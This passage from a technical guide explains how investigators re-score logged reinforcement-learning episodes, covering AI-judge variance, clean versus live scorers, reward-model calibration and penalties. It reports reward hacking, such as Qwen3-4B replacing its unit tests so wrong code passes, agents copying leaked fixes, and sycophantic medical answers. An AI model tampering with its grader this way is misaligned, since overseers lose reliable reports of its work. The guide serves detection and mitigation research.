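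The second score is straightforward only for a single response. In a longer episode, the environment never executed the lost call and the agent's later actions were all reactions to getting no result, so nobody can recover what it would have done with one.

The replay also has to use the parser from training rather than the one from deployment. Wang and Sang found that verl does its own parsing, so installing a new parser in the serving software had no effect on training. The training parser may therefore drop tool calls that work for customers, or accept ones that the deployment parser drops.

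The model itself causes some bad calls. Llama-3.1-8B had a tool for testing its code, but on 23 of 100 problems it tried to call the function it was supposed to write. A more tolerant parser would not have helped, because the calls named the wrong function.

### How many times to run an AI judge

Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models to compare pairs of responses to 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the same judge's majority verdict, but the rate varied widely by task. About a third of the tasks had no disagreement, and 28% had more than 20%. When the judges instead scored one response from 1 to 10, a single score had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points.

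Many failures will be easier to judge than these, because the models were older and Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality. *ListQA* (2026) ran a larger judge five times on the same 9,045 answers from each of three models. Between 86% and 90% of the answers received the same score every time. The averages over all the answers moved by no more than 0.0017, but an investigator with one failure could have an answer like the 10% to 14% whose scores changed.

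Temperature controls how random the judge's output is, and setting it to zero reduces the variation. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. Some variation usually remains at zero. Yagubyan's two judges still differed from their own majority verdicts in 2.8% and 7.9% of runs, probably because of rounding and batching on the provider's servers.

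For re-scoring, though, the judge should run at the temperature used in training, because the variation between its runs was part of the reward. If training called the judge once per episode and the judge passes a given failure in 3 out of 10 runs, training would have rewarded about 3 in 10 such episodes. At temperature 0, the same judge might fail it every time. Temperature 0 is still a reasonable shortcut for estimating an average, since the scores from Sunkavalli's judges changed by no more than 9 points out of 1,000 between temperatures 0 and 0.7.

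Yagubyan also calculated how many runs it takes for their majority verdict to match the majority verdict of all 50. The majority of three runs matched 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 matched 95% of the time. For the less stable half of the tasks, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%.

A sensible start is 11 runs on the failure and 11 on each response it is compared with. If the verdicts split or the average scores are close, the investigator can go up to 50. If the runs are independent and one score has a margin of ±1.2, the margin for an average is about ±0.36 after 11 runs and ±0.17 after 50. If the verdicts are still split after 50 runs, the split is the result to report.

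Pairwise comparisons should order the responses by the same rule as in training. One of Yagubyan's judges favored the response shown first in 21 of 29 tasks.

More runs will not correct a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient, as Sunkavalli found with the essay graders. That matters less here than in an exam, because the investigator wants to know what score the training judge would have given, even if that score is wrong.

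Unit tests need fewer repeats. Shen and colleagues evaluated 46 patches a second time and got the same result for every one. Two or three runs will usually expose a test that passes only some of the time.

### Scoring the failure and splitting the total

Once the scorer passes the reproduction check, scoring the failure is usually quick. The investigator should report each component of the reward as well as the total, because the total can hide a decline in one component. Verma trained a search agent on a weighted sum of correctness, grounding, cost and other terms. The agent improved on grounding and cost while fewer of its answers were correct, and the training score looked healthy throughout.

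Suppose an agent of this kind gives a wrong answer, quotes a real source and makes only one search. With invented weights, its reward is:

- correctness: 1.0 × 0 = 0
- grounding: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3
- low cost: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
- total: 0.5

The agent earned 0.5 without getting anything right. If the logged reward is 0.4, the listed components don't account for it, and the investigator should look for a missing one, such as a length penalty. If the tool responses are lost, the investigator can't compute the grounding term but can still report that the total lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Whether 0.5 is high depends on what other responses to the same prompt earn.

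The whole loop looks like this in pseudocode:

```
scorer = load(reward_version, parser_version, weights, judge_settings)

def prepare(episode):
    if not scorer.needs_state:
        return episode.text, None
    env = restore(episode.start_state, episode.random_state, network=False)
    for step in episode.steps:
        output = env.run(step.command, step.time_limit)
        if mask(output) != mask(step.output):
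            return COULD_NOT_REPLAY
    return episode.text, env

# 1. Reproduction check, on high and low rewards
for episode in ordinary_episodes:
    inputs = prepare(episode)
    if inputs is COULD_NOT_REPLAY:
        count_as_lost(episode)
    elif abs(scorer.total(inputs) - episode.logged_reward) > tolerance:
        stop("The scorer or the log does not match training")

# 2. Parser check
if visible_calls(failure.text) != scorer.parser(failure.text):
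    warn("The parser changed or dropped a tool call")

# 3. Score the failure
inputs = prepare(failure)
if inputs is COULD_NOT_REPLAY:
    report("Could not score")
else:
    scores = [scorer.components(inputs) for i in range(repeats)]
    report(scores, failure.logged_reward)
```

For a judge that varies between runs, the first check should compare averages over many episodes, since single scores will often differ.

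### Tools for re-scoring stored logs

Existing tools can do some of this. Inspect's `inspect score` command scores a stored log without generating the responses again. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, the command uses the log's original scorer unless the user names another, which can be a file containing the training reward. By default, it writes a new log file containing both the old and new scores. A Python version of the command can run several judges on the same log. Braintrust, a commercial evaluation platform, also lets users select logged outputs and run a scorer on them.

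These tools mainly help with stored text. Re-scoring a log in Inspect does not rerun the agent's actions, so if the scorer inspects files, someone has to save or rebuild them. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* notes that the scorer receives only what existed before an error, so a scorer for crashed episodes needs to handle missing data.

According to UK AISI's reference page *inspect score*, the command uses the model recorded in the log unless the user overrides it. If the log comes from a later evaluation rather than from training, its judge may not be the one used in training, so the defaults are also worth checking.

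The same page warns that the command runs code named in the log, and advises using it only on trusted logs. UK AISI has since changed the command so that it prints what it loads and no longer imports a scorer file just because its name appears in a log. An investigator should still run it on an isolated machine, particularly if the agent under investigation could write to its own log.

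## Episodes in which the agent changed or deceived the scorer

A logged reward is hard to interpret if the policy could access its own grader. A coding agent with a full score may have fixed the bug, or it may have altered the tests that check for it. Rerunning the tests in the agent's workspace doesn't show which happened, because altered tests will pass again. The investigator therefore needs one score from the scorer as it stood during the episode (the live scorer) and another from a clean scorer.

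### Comparing the live and clean scores

The logged reward is normally the live score. If the episode wasn't scored during training, the investigator can restore the agent's final workspace, including any changes to the scorer, and run the scorer there. For the clean score, the investigator copies only the agent's solution into a fresh environment with the original tests.

The clean scorer should be the live scorer without the agent's changes. If the investigator also makes the tests stricter, that could cause a gap between the scores, so any improved tests should produce a third score. New tests can also be wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes six tests that an AI judge had approved as blocking an exploit. Each had a bug that made it reject the reference solution too.

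With "high" and "low" judged against other responses to the same prompt, there are four possible pairs:

| Logged reward | Clean reward | What the pair suggests | Innocent cause to exclude first |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The solution earns its reward without any change to the scorer, though the agent may still have tampered or deceived both copies | The "clean" copy contained files the agent had changed, or reused a stored result |
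| High | Low | The agent's change to the scorer raised the reward | The clean scorer is a different version, the replay lost a file, or a test passes only some of the time |
| Low | High | The agent's change spoiled the grading of a good solution | A parser bug, crash or time limit spoiled the original grading, or an audit had already set the reward to zero |
| Low | Low | The solution failed, and so did any tampering | The same parser bug affected both scores |

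A high logged reward with a low clean one can be a false alarm, even though this pattern looks most like cheating. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) includes this kind of comparison in a benchmark where agents improve small machine-learning models. The agent can edit the script that reports its model's test result, and a reference script computes the result again. In control episodes, where the agent made no edits, the two results still disagreed in 7 of 120 episodes with one language model and 4 of 120 with another.

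Atinafu and Cohen therefore look for further evidence, such as a changed hash of the evaluation script or a log entry showing that the training code opened held-out data. They label a mismatch without such evidence "inconclusive".

Repeated runs can rule out unstable tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of Xiaomi models, describes running the tests eight times on coding tasks with a known solution and requiring the same outcome each time. If the mismatch remains after these checks, the investigator should look in the trajectory for the action that altered the scorer, then make only that change to the clean scorer. If the score goes from low to high, the change explains the mismatch.

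### How Qwen3-4B learned to replace its tests

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a coding environment that let a model replace the tests used to score it. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, had to solve medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The prompt named the function that would test the solution but did not show it or suggest replacing it. If the response defined a function with the same name, the environment ran the model's version instead of the real tests.

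Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3. For code that compiles, the possible pairs are:

| Response | Logged reward | Clean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaves the tests alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct, replaces the tests and passes its own | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct, replaces the tests and fails its own | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, replaces the tests and passes its own | 3.5 | 0.5 |
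| Wrong, replaces the tests and fails its own | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, leaves the tests alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained the model for 200 steps, with 256 responses per step. Before training, only 0.09% of responses hacked the tests or tried to, which would be about one response every four or five steps. Yet the model was exploiting the flaw after about 80 to 100 steps.

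By the end of training, about 79% of the model's responses to evaluation problems were wrong but passed its own tests. The rate was close to 0% for the original model and for one trained without the flaw, so training with the flaw caused the behavior.

Another 14% of responses replaced the tests even though they solved the problem correctly and would have passed anyway. Both scorers give these responses 3.5, the same as honest solutions. An investigator who relied on the gap between the scores would find the 79% but miss these, which make up about 15% of all the responses that tried to override the tests.

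The unneeded attempts also matter for later training. In some runs, they became less common toward the end while plain hacks increased, so the model was losing the habit of giving a correct answer. The researchers also tried using perfect labels to remove every successful hack from training. Attempts to replace the tests still grew, and successful hacks rose to 0.9%. Penalizing successful hacks instead kept them at about 0%. Each method had only three training runs, so the difference between 0.9% and 0% is weak evidence, but the model clearly kept tampering when successful hacks were removed from training.

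### Finding attempts that the scores don't reveal

To find unneeded attempts, the investigator has to look at what the agent did to the scorer, whatever the solution earned. Writing a test isn't suspicious in itself, since programmers do it all the time. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, used the same flaw in a study of 325 training runs and needed a rule for telling harmless tests from harmful ones. They call a replacement test function harmful if it does any of the following:

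- accepts a trivial placeholder in place of a solution
- rejects the reference solution
- checks strictly less than the real tests

An investigator can apply the same rule to any altered scorer by giving it one answer known to be bad and one known to be good. Deng and colleagues count a correct solution with a harmful test function as a hack on the grounds that it shows intent. Applying the rule shows that the replacement scorer would have accepted bad work, but a small model might also write a weak test out of incompetence, so establishing intent requires further evidence.

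Other audits use a narrower definition. The AI judge in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) has instructions to pass an agent that "did not achieve reward", even if it tried to cheat. That rule makes sense for counting genuine benchmark successes, but it is a poor one for studying a policy's habits because it leaves out every failed attempt to cheat.

Failed attempts to change the scorer can come early in training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two other small models on LeetCode problems and gave them permission to rewrite the tests, but did not prompt them to. During roughly the first ten steps, many responses rewrote the tests, but most of the new tests rejected the model's own solution. The models then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. After about 25 steps, they went back to rewriting the tests, now with versions that passed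 trivially. This pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. An audit of only the high-reward episodes would have missed the first phase, when both the live and clean scores were usually low.

### When the agent deceives an unchanged scorer

Re-scoring an episode with a clean copy of the scorer helps only if the agent changed the original. A response that misled an AI judge will probably mislead an identical judge too.

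Wong and colleagues built a medical chat environment in which an AI judge compares the model's answer with a physician's. The judge gives 1 if the two agree, 0.5 if the answer is wrong but agrees with a diagnosis the patient suggested, and 0 otherwise. The partial credit imitates a faulty judge that rewards answers for pleasing the user. A response that endorses the patient's mistaken diagnosis earns 0.5 both in the log and from a clean copy of the judge, so re-scoring with the copy does not expose the fault. The investigator has to compare the response with the physician's answer alone, which gives it 0.

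That comparison doesn't help when the patient is right, as in half of the training prompts. The model then earns 1 for agreeing, whether it worked out the diagnosis or deferred to the patient. To find out which, the investigator can ask the question again without the patient's suggestion. Wong and colleagues measured the model's medical ability with questions that didn't suggest an answer.

A clean copy of a deceived judge is still useful for measuring how often the deception works. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests judges on fixed strings they should reject, using the same settings as in training, so the measured false-acceptance rate applies to the reward the policy will receive.

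Copied solutions also score well when the scorer is intact, because only the trajectory can show where a solution came from. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that recovered fixes from a project's version history or from other copies of its code. The tests were intact and the code passed them, so both scores were high. In the benchmark by Atinafu and Cohen, protecting the evaluation script stopped scripted attacks on it, but attacks that used held-out data during training still succeeded in all 120 episodes with each language model.

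When tests accept bad work, an independent judgment can replace the clean scorer. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, a coding agent attempts each task four times, and a second agent reviews the attempts, the tests and the reference solution. The reviewer first states what a correct solution requires, then judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the reward. A passing solution that the reviewer considers wrong suggests that the tests are incomplete, while a failing solution that it considers right suggests that the tests are too strict or that something broke while they ran. The reviewer can also be wrong, so a disagreement marks the task for further review.

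### What developers do about confirmed cases

Some developers use a clean scorer during training. *Maco-RL* describes isolating the protected test files and restoring them, so that the agent's edits cannot affect the final score. If this works, the logged reward is already the clean reward, and an investigator will find an edit to the tests only by reading the trajectory.

Xiaomi's system also corrects rewards after an episode. A grading agent examines groups of attempts at the same coding task, and when it confirms that one relied on a leaked or external answer, the system sets that attempt's reward to zero. It then recalculates the group's average and each attempt's advantage, which at this stage is its reward minus that average. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts pass and two of the eight used a leaked answer:

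| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 8/16 = 0.5 | 6/16 = 0.375 |
| Advantage of an honest pass | +0.5 | +0.625 |
| Advantage of a confirmed hack | +0.5 | −0.375 |
| Advantage of an honest failure | −0.5 | −0.375 |

With the correction, training discourages the hacks instead of encouraging them and gives the honest solutions more credit. But this works only if some attempt passes honestly. If the two hacks had been the only passes, every corrected reward would be 0, and so would the average and the hacks' advantage.

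With this correction, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout the training of both MiMo-V2.6 models. That figure excludes any hacks the grader missed. Each training step used about 25,000 episodes, so 1% of a full batch would be about 250 episodes.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes excluding confirmed hacks from training and flagging suspicious cases for review. Exclusion stops an episode from reinforcing the hack but doesn't train the model to avoid it. For this reason, the penalty did slightly better than exclusion in the LeetCode experiments, although it risks penalizing episodes that contain no hack when the labels are wrong.

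Corrections like these complicate re-scoring. An episode with a leaked answer may have a test reward of 1 and a corrected reward of 0, and only the corrected reward affected the policy. If the log holds the corrected reward, the episode will have a low logged reward but a high score under the clean tests, which looks like a grading error. If the log holds only the test reward, the investigator could conclude that training encouraged a behavior it had discouraged. The investigator should find out whether the pipeline wrote the log before or after the correction.

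### Tracing confirmed cases to their tasks

The developers of Occamy-1.0, the office-work model mentioned earlier, audited 4,352 trajectories and confirmed four cases of reward hacking. All four were repeated attempts at the same task. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026), the model's technical report, describes the audit in three stages:

1. Programs search for known signs of manipulation and for unusual patterns, such as a high reward after very little work.
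2. A reviewer reads each trajectory in the context of its task, and a second, independent review covers every case that the first did not clear.
3. The auditors check the high-risk cases against the raw tool calls and the evidence from the grader.

A case counts as confirmed only if a specific action can be linked to manipulation of the evaluation. Cases with missing evidence remain "unknown" and go to a person. Confirmed cases also help improve the first-stage programs.

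The developers conclude that at their model's scale, the hacking came mainly from exploitable tasks and graders rather than from strategic deception by the model. The concentration in one task supports this and suggests repairing that task before changing the whole reward. But it is weak evidence about deception in general, because four attempts at one task are closer to one observation than to four, and subtle deception is the kind of case most likely to be labeled "unknown".

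Some of the tasks were impossible to complete with the tools provided, so the model could earn reward only by making something up or going around the intended tools. Developers often select training tasks by their pass rate, and a few such successes can make an impossible task look suitable. The Occamy developers now apply the same safeguards when choosing tasks as they do in training. They also add the grading files only after the agent has finished, so it can't read them.

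When several episodes have high logged rewards but low clean rewards, grouping them by task can help locate the cause. A cluster in one task suggests a fault in that task, while cases spread over many unrelated tasks suggest a shared weakness in the grader or a more general tendency in the policy.

### Checking an experience before learning from it

The audits above examine an episode after the agent has produced it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, add a check before each new experience can influence the agent. The method works on transitions, each of which records one situation, the agent's action, the reward and the situation that followed. If the reward differs enough from what a learned reward model predicted, the method carries out these steps:

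1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains one on the existing data and the other on the same data plus the new transition.
2. It lets both copies act and scores their behavior with an estimator that stays frozen during the comparison.
3. It keeps the transition only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

The estimator adds up the predicted rewards for the next n steps and a prediction of everything after that:

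r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the predicted rewards, Q is the predicted value from step n onward, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The estimator serves as a clean scorer because its predictions come from experience the method has already accepted.

In one test, an agent has to move a box upward, but a faulty cell gives 5 points whenever the agent steps on it. Collecting those points repeatedly moves the box down. The copy of the agent that learns from the 5-point reward heads for the faulty cell. The estimator has learned to score moving the box up highly, so it gives this copy a lower score, and the method discards the transition.

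The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in seven simulated environments, with ten runs in each. Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the estimator is never wrong about a copy's true performance by more than ε, the method will reject any transition that would lower true performance by more than 2ε. The threshold is 2ε because the method compares two scores, each of which can be wrong by up to ε. With an error of up to 5 points, for example, it will reject any transition that loses more than 10 points but may accept one that loses less.

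Discarding bad transitions worked better here than punishing them, the reverse of the LeetCode result. The trial copies learned from punished examples to avoid the exploit, so the comparison was less able to detect it. The checks also made training on the simulated robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Training trial copies of a large language model would take far more compute, and the experiments did not include one.

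The estimator first needs to learn from examples that contain no hacking. Without this training, the method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The estimator also needs accurate information about what happened. In a tomato-watering game, stepping into a bucket made every tomato look watered, and the method prevented hacking only when the researchers gave it a simulation that tracked the tomatoes' true state. A clean scorer has the same weakness if it reads an agent's account of the final state instead of checking the state itself.

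The method cannot correct a reward that was wrong from the start. Opryshko and colleagues give the CoastRunners boat as an example. An estimator trained on ordinary races would already assign high value to hitting targets, so it would have no basis for rejecting the experience of circling the lagoon.

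## Deciding whether a score is high

A verifier's score is usually easy to interpret, since 1 means the tests passed and 0 means they didn't. A reward model's score is harder to interpret. If a failure scores 2.1, you can't tell from that number alone whether training would have encouraged it.

### Why a raw score has no absolute meaning

The preference formula given earlier is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise comparisons into scores. For a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

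e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂))

where r is the reward model's score. Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(x, y₁) gives the earlier version, which contains only the difference between the two scores.

Now add a constant c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response. The difference becomes

(r(x, y₁) + c(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + c(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

and the predicted preference stays the same. The constant could be 3 for a tax question and −40 for a request for a poem, and the model would still predict every comparison exactly as before. Training on comparisons rewards only correct predictions, so it does nothing to fix the constant.

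The constant also makes no difference to the best policy that reinforcement learning could find. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved this for the usual setup, in which the policy earns reward but pays a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The best policy there gives each response a probability proportional to

(reference model's probability) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

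where β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every response to the prompt, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

The zero point of a reward model's scores is a convention. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), InstructGPT's developers shifted their reward model's output so that answers written by labelers scored 0 on average. They shifted every prompt's scores by the same amount, so a mediocre answer could still score above 0 on a prompt where the model adds a large constant to every answer's score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before using such scores for decisions like safety gating. Without calibration, a rule such as "flag every response above 3" has no clear meaning.

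The constants can carry some information about which prompts have better answers. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to select the best 30% of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts. The responses with the highest raw scores had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, lowered the selected responses' average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models.

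A constant shared by the scores of all responses to a prompt matters if developers used raw scores to choose fine-tuning data from many prompts, because a failure's raw score then decided whether it was included. In reinforcement learning that compares responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels out.

### Comparing the failure with other responses to the same prompt

Suppose an investigator has one failure and eight other responses for each of two prompts. On prompt A, the other responses score 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6.

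| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure's score | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Mean of the other eight | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Standard deviation of the other eight | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Failure's distance from the mean | 2.9 deviations above | 2.7 deviations below |
| Predicted chance that a judge prefers the failure to a response scoring the mean | 75% | 27% |

The failure on prompt B has the higher raw score, but it is the one the reward model disfavors. (The standard deviation here divides by eight. Software that divides by seven will give 0.40, and 2.75 deviations for prompt A.)

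The best comparison responses are the ones scored alongside the failure during training, if the log includes them. Otherwise, the investigator can sample new ones from the same version of the policy, with the same sampling settings, and run the same scorer on them. With only eight comparison responses, a failure that was no different from the others would still score highest about 11% of the time. With 64, that falls to 1.5%.

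The other responses may contain the same failure. If a policy has learned to flatter users and all nine responses do it, a flattering response's score will look ordinary even if the reward model strongly favors flattery. The investigator should sort the responses by whether they show the behavior and compare the scores of the two groups. If nearly all of them show it, an earlier version of the policy may produce some that don't, or the investigator can write a pair of responses that differ only in the behavior.

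Measuring a gap in standard deviations can also make a trivial difference look large. Suppose the other eight scores lie between 1.00 and 1.03, with a standard deviation of 0.011, and the failure scores 1.05. That is about three standard deviations above their mean, but the predicted chance that a judge prefers the failure to a typical response is only 51%. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise when scores are this close together. In its tests with a Bradley–Terry reward, training without the division gave better and more varied responses. Reporting the raw gap alongside the number of standard deviations lets readers recognize such cases.

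Raw gaps from two reward models are harder to compare because the models may use different scales. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) therefore divides each model's gaps by the standard deviation of that model's scores. An investigator checking whether a new reward model has fixed a problem in the old one needs to make the same adjustment.

### How training makes the same comparison

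*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, introduced a training method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of responses to each question, 64 in that report, and each response's advantage is its score standardized within the group:

(its score − the group's mean) / the group's standard deviation

Any constant added to every score in the group cancels. *DeepSeekMath* points out that comparing scores within a group suits reward models, which are typically trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

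During training, the failure is part of its own group, so it moves the mean toward its own score and widens the spread. Including prompt A's failure changes the mean to 1.12 and the standard deviation to 0.49, so its advantage is +2.0, not +2.9. Prompt B's failure gets −1.9. No response in a group of nine can have an advantage above √8, or about 2.8, whatever its score. The distance from the other responses is better for judging how unusual a score is, while the advantage is better for estimating how strongly training would have reinforced or discouraged the response.

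An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares the reward with a critic's prediction instead of a group average. A constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt still cancels if the critic has learned what responses to that prompt usually score.

The comparison with the rest of the group also matters when a verifier sets the reward. In a group of eight, a response that passes the tests gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one to pass, but +0.38 if seven pass. A coding agent that gets a reward of 1 by cheating therefore receives seven times the advantage on the harder task. Agents also have the most to gain from cheating on hard tasks.

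A group of two gives very little information. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two scores, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of their difference. This is why totals of 1 and 2 got the same push in the earlier two-response example.

Small differences in score can still add up if they are consistent. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small language models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. An AI judge that preferred one animal, such as elephants, scored the lists, which never contained the animal's name. Kim and Choi compared each model with a copy trained under a judge that preferred a different animal. The animal accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect on the scores. Even so, in 17 of 46 valid setups, the trained model shifted measurably toward its own judge's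 animal. Removing only the difference between the two judges' scores eliminated this shift.

The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and often had no detectable effect on the model's answers. Still, the result is a reason to test a failure on many prompts, because a behavior that scores slightly higher on nearly all of them may have been reinforced more in total than one that scores very high on a single prompt.

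### The penalty for drifting from the reference model

Reward-model scores are often only part of what training maximized. Many setups also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. In the common version that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the full reward is

r(x, y) − β × (log of the policy's probability − log of the reference model's probability)

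The part in brackets is the log-ratio. Suppose β is 0.05 and the failure on prompt A has a log-ratio of 30. In a response of 300 tokens, that would mean the policy makes each token about 11% more likely, on average, than the reference model does. If the other eight responses have a log-ratio of 4, the rewards become:

- failure: 2.1 − 0.05 × 30 = 0.6
- other responses, on average: 1.0 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.8

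Including the penalty moves the failure's score from far above average to slightly below it. An investigator who left out the penalty would report that training favored the response at this point, when training mildly discouraged it.

Training may still have encouraged the failure earlier. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are usually identical, so every log-ratio is 0 and the failure keeps its full lead of 1.1. If the others' log-ratios are 4, the failure stays ahead until its own reaches 26. Training would have encouraged the failure until about that point, then discouraged it. The investigator should therefore calculate the penalty with the version of the policy that produced the episode and, if the weights still exist, with a few earlier versions.

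The training method determines whether the penalty belongs in the score. With PPO, the penalty is normally part of the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that the reward model's score is usually added at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens. A log containing only the final token's reward would therefore omit most of the penalty.

In GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* and *Part I* (2025) describe it, the penalty is a term in the training objective, separate from the reward. The failure on prompt A therefore keeps its advantage of +2.0 while the penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model. Subtracting 1.5 from the failure's logged reward would be a mistake. Some GRPO recipes, including the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), have no penalty.

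The formula for the penalty can also differ. *AutoRule* (2025) used the plain log-ratio with PPO, but with GRPO it used

e^(−log-ratio) − 1 + log-ratio

which is never negative. For 300 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.1 each, the plain version adds up to 30 and this one to about 1.5, so the investigator needs the formula from the training code as well as the coefficient.

### Length penalties and multi-part rewards

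Developers often add shaping terms, which are small bonuses or penalties that steer the policy toward a preferred style or length. *AutoRule*, for example, sets a target length of 300 and subtracts ½ × (length / 300) − ½ from the reward. A response of length 300 loses nothing, one of 600 loses 0.5, and one of 150 gains 0.25.

If this rule had applied to prompt A, where the failure was 600 long and the other responses were 300, the failure's score would have dropped from 2.1 to 1.6, level with the best of the others. The rule would instead help a short failure, such as an unhelpful one-line refusal, which could gain almost 0.5 and end up above some honest attempts that the reward model scored higher.

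Adding up the parts of a reward can give the wrong total. The coding tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) give partial credit for each requirement, but the whole reward becomes zero if the agent breaks something that previously worked. An agent that meets nine of ten requirements and breaks one existing feature gets zero, but an investigator who scored only the requirements would give it 0.9.

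A component can also make up much of the total without favoring any response. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) warns that a reward for correct formatting may reach its maximum early in training and dominate the sum. Once every response earns the formatting points, those points raise the failure's total and the group's mean by the same amount. The investigator should compare the failure with the other responses on each component as well as on the total.

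The order of standardizing and adding component scores also affects the advantage. Liu and colleagues, who showed that different totals can produce identical advantages, propose standardizing each component within the group before adding them. A failure can get a different advantage under their method than under ordinary GRPO, which adds first, even if every component score is the same, so the investigator has to use the same order as training did.

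### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's goblin investigation, mentioned earlier, was a large-scale matched comparison. It began in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked that a check of the model's verbal habits include them. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

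The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators looked at where the words appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality. But the Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful with language, so the prompt alone might have caused the difference.

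The investigators tested the reward with the same-task comparison described earlier, using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The Nerdy reward stood out by favoring the creature outputs in 76.2% of datasets.

That figure counts datasets, though some retellings treat it as the share of individual pairs in which the creature output won. OpenAI did not report that share. The figure also doesn't show how large the advantage was, because a dataset counts as positive whether the creature outputs led by a small margin or a wide one.

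OpenAI did not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If the reward neither favored nor penalized the creatures and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would be positive by chance about 1.3% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence if the reward was chosen in advance. It is weaker if the reward was picked because it stood out among many, since someone who checks 50 such neutral rewards has roughly an even chance of finding at least one result like this. There was already reason to suspect the Nerdy reward, because the goblins were concentrated in Nerdy conversations.

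Comparing outputs for the same task removes the effect of the prompt, but the outputs could still differ in other ways. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The comparison therefore can't separate the word's effect on the score from the effect of the style around it. This hardly mattered for OpenAI's purposes, because either effect would have made goblins more common.

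The comparison also did not explain why the model mentioned goblins outside Nerdy conversations. OpenAI attributed this to transfer from Nerdy training, because use of the words had risen in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt.

It also described how the habit could sustain itself. The reward favors playful outputs, some of which mention goblins, so the model produces more of them. Developers then reuse some of these outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example text, and the next model uses the word more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

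OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the cause was known, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. A low score under the current reward therefore doesn't rule out rewards as the source of a similar habit, because an earlier model may have learned the habit from a different reward and passed it on through its outputs.

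A blog post, *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, notes that OpenAI's account gives no absolute rates, confidence intervals or breakdown by type of task. OpenAI also didn't estimate how much of the effect came from the prompt, the reward, or the fine-tuning data. The missing absolute rates matter because a rise of 175% could mean one goblin in a million responses becoming nearly three. An investigator writing up a similar case should report absolute rates, the number of datasets and the average difference in reward.

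### Comparing early and late training logs

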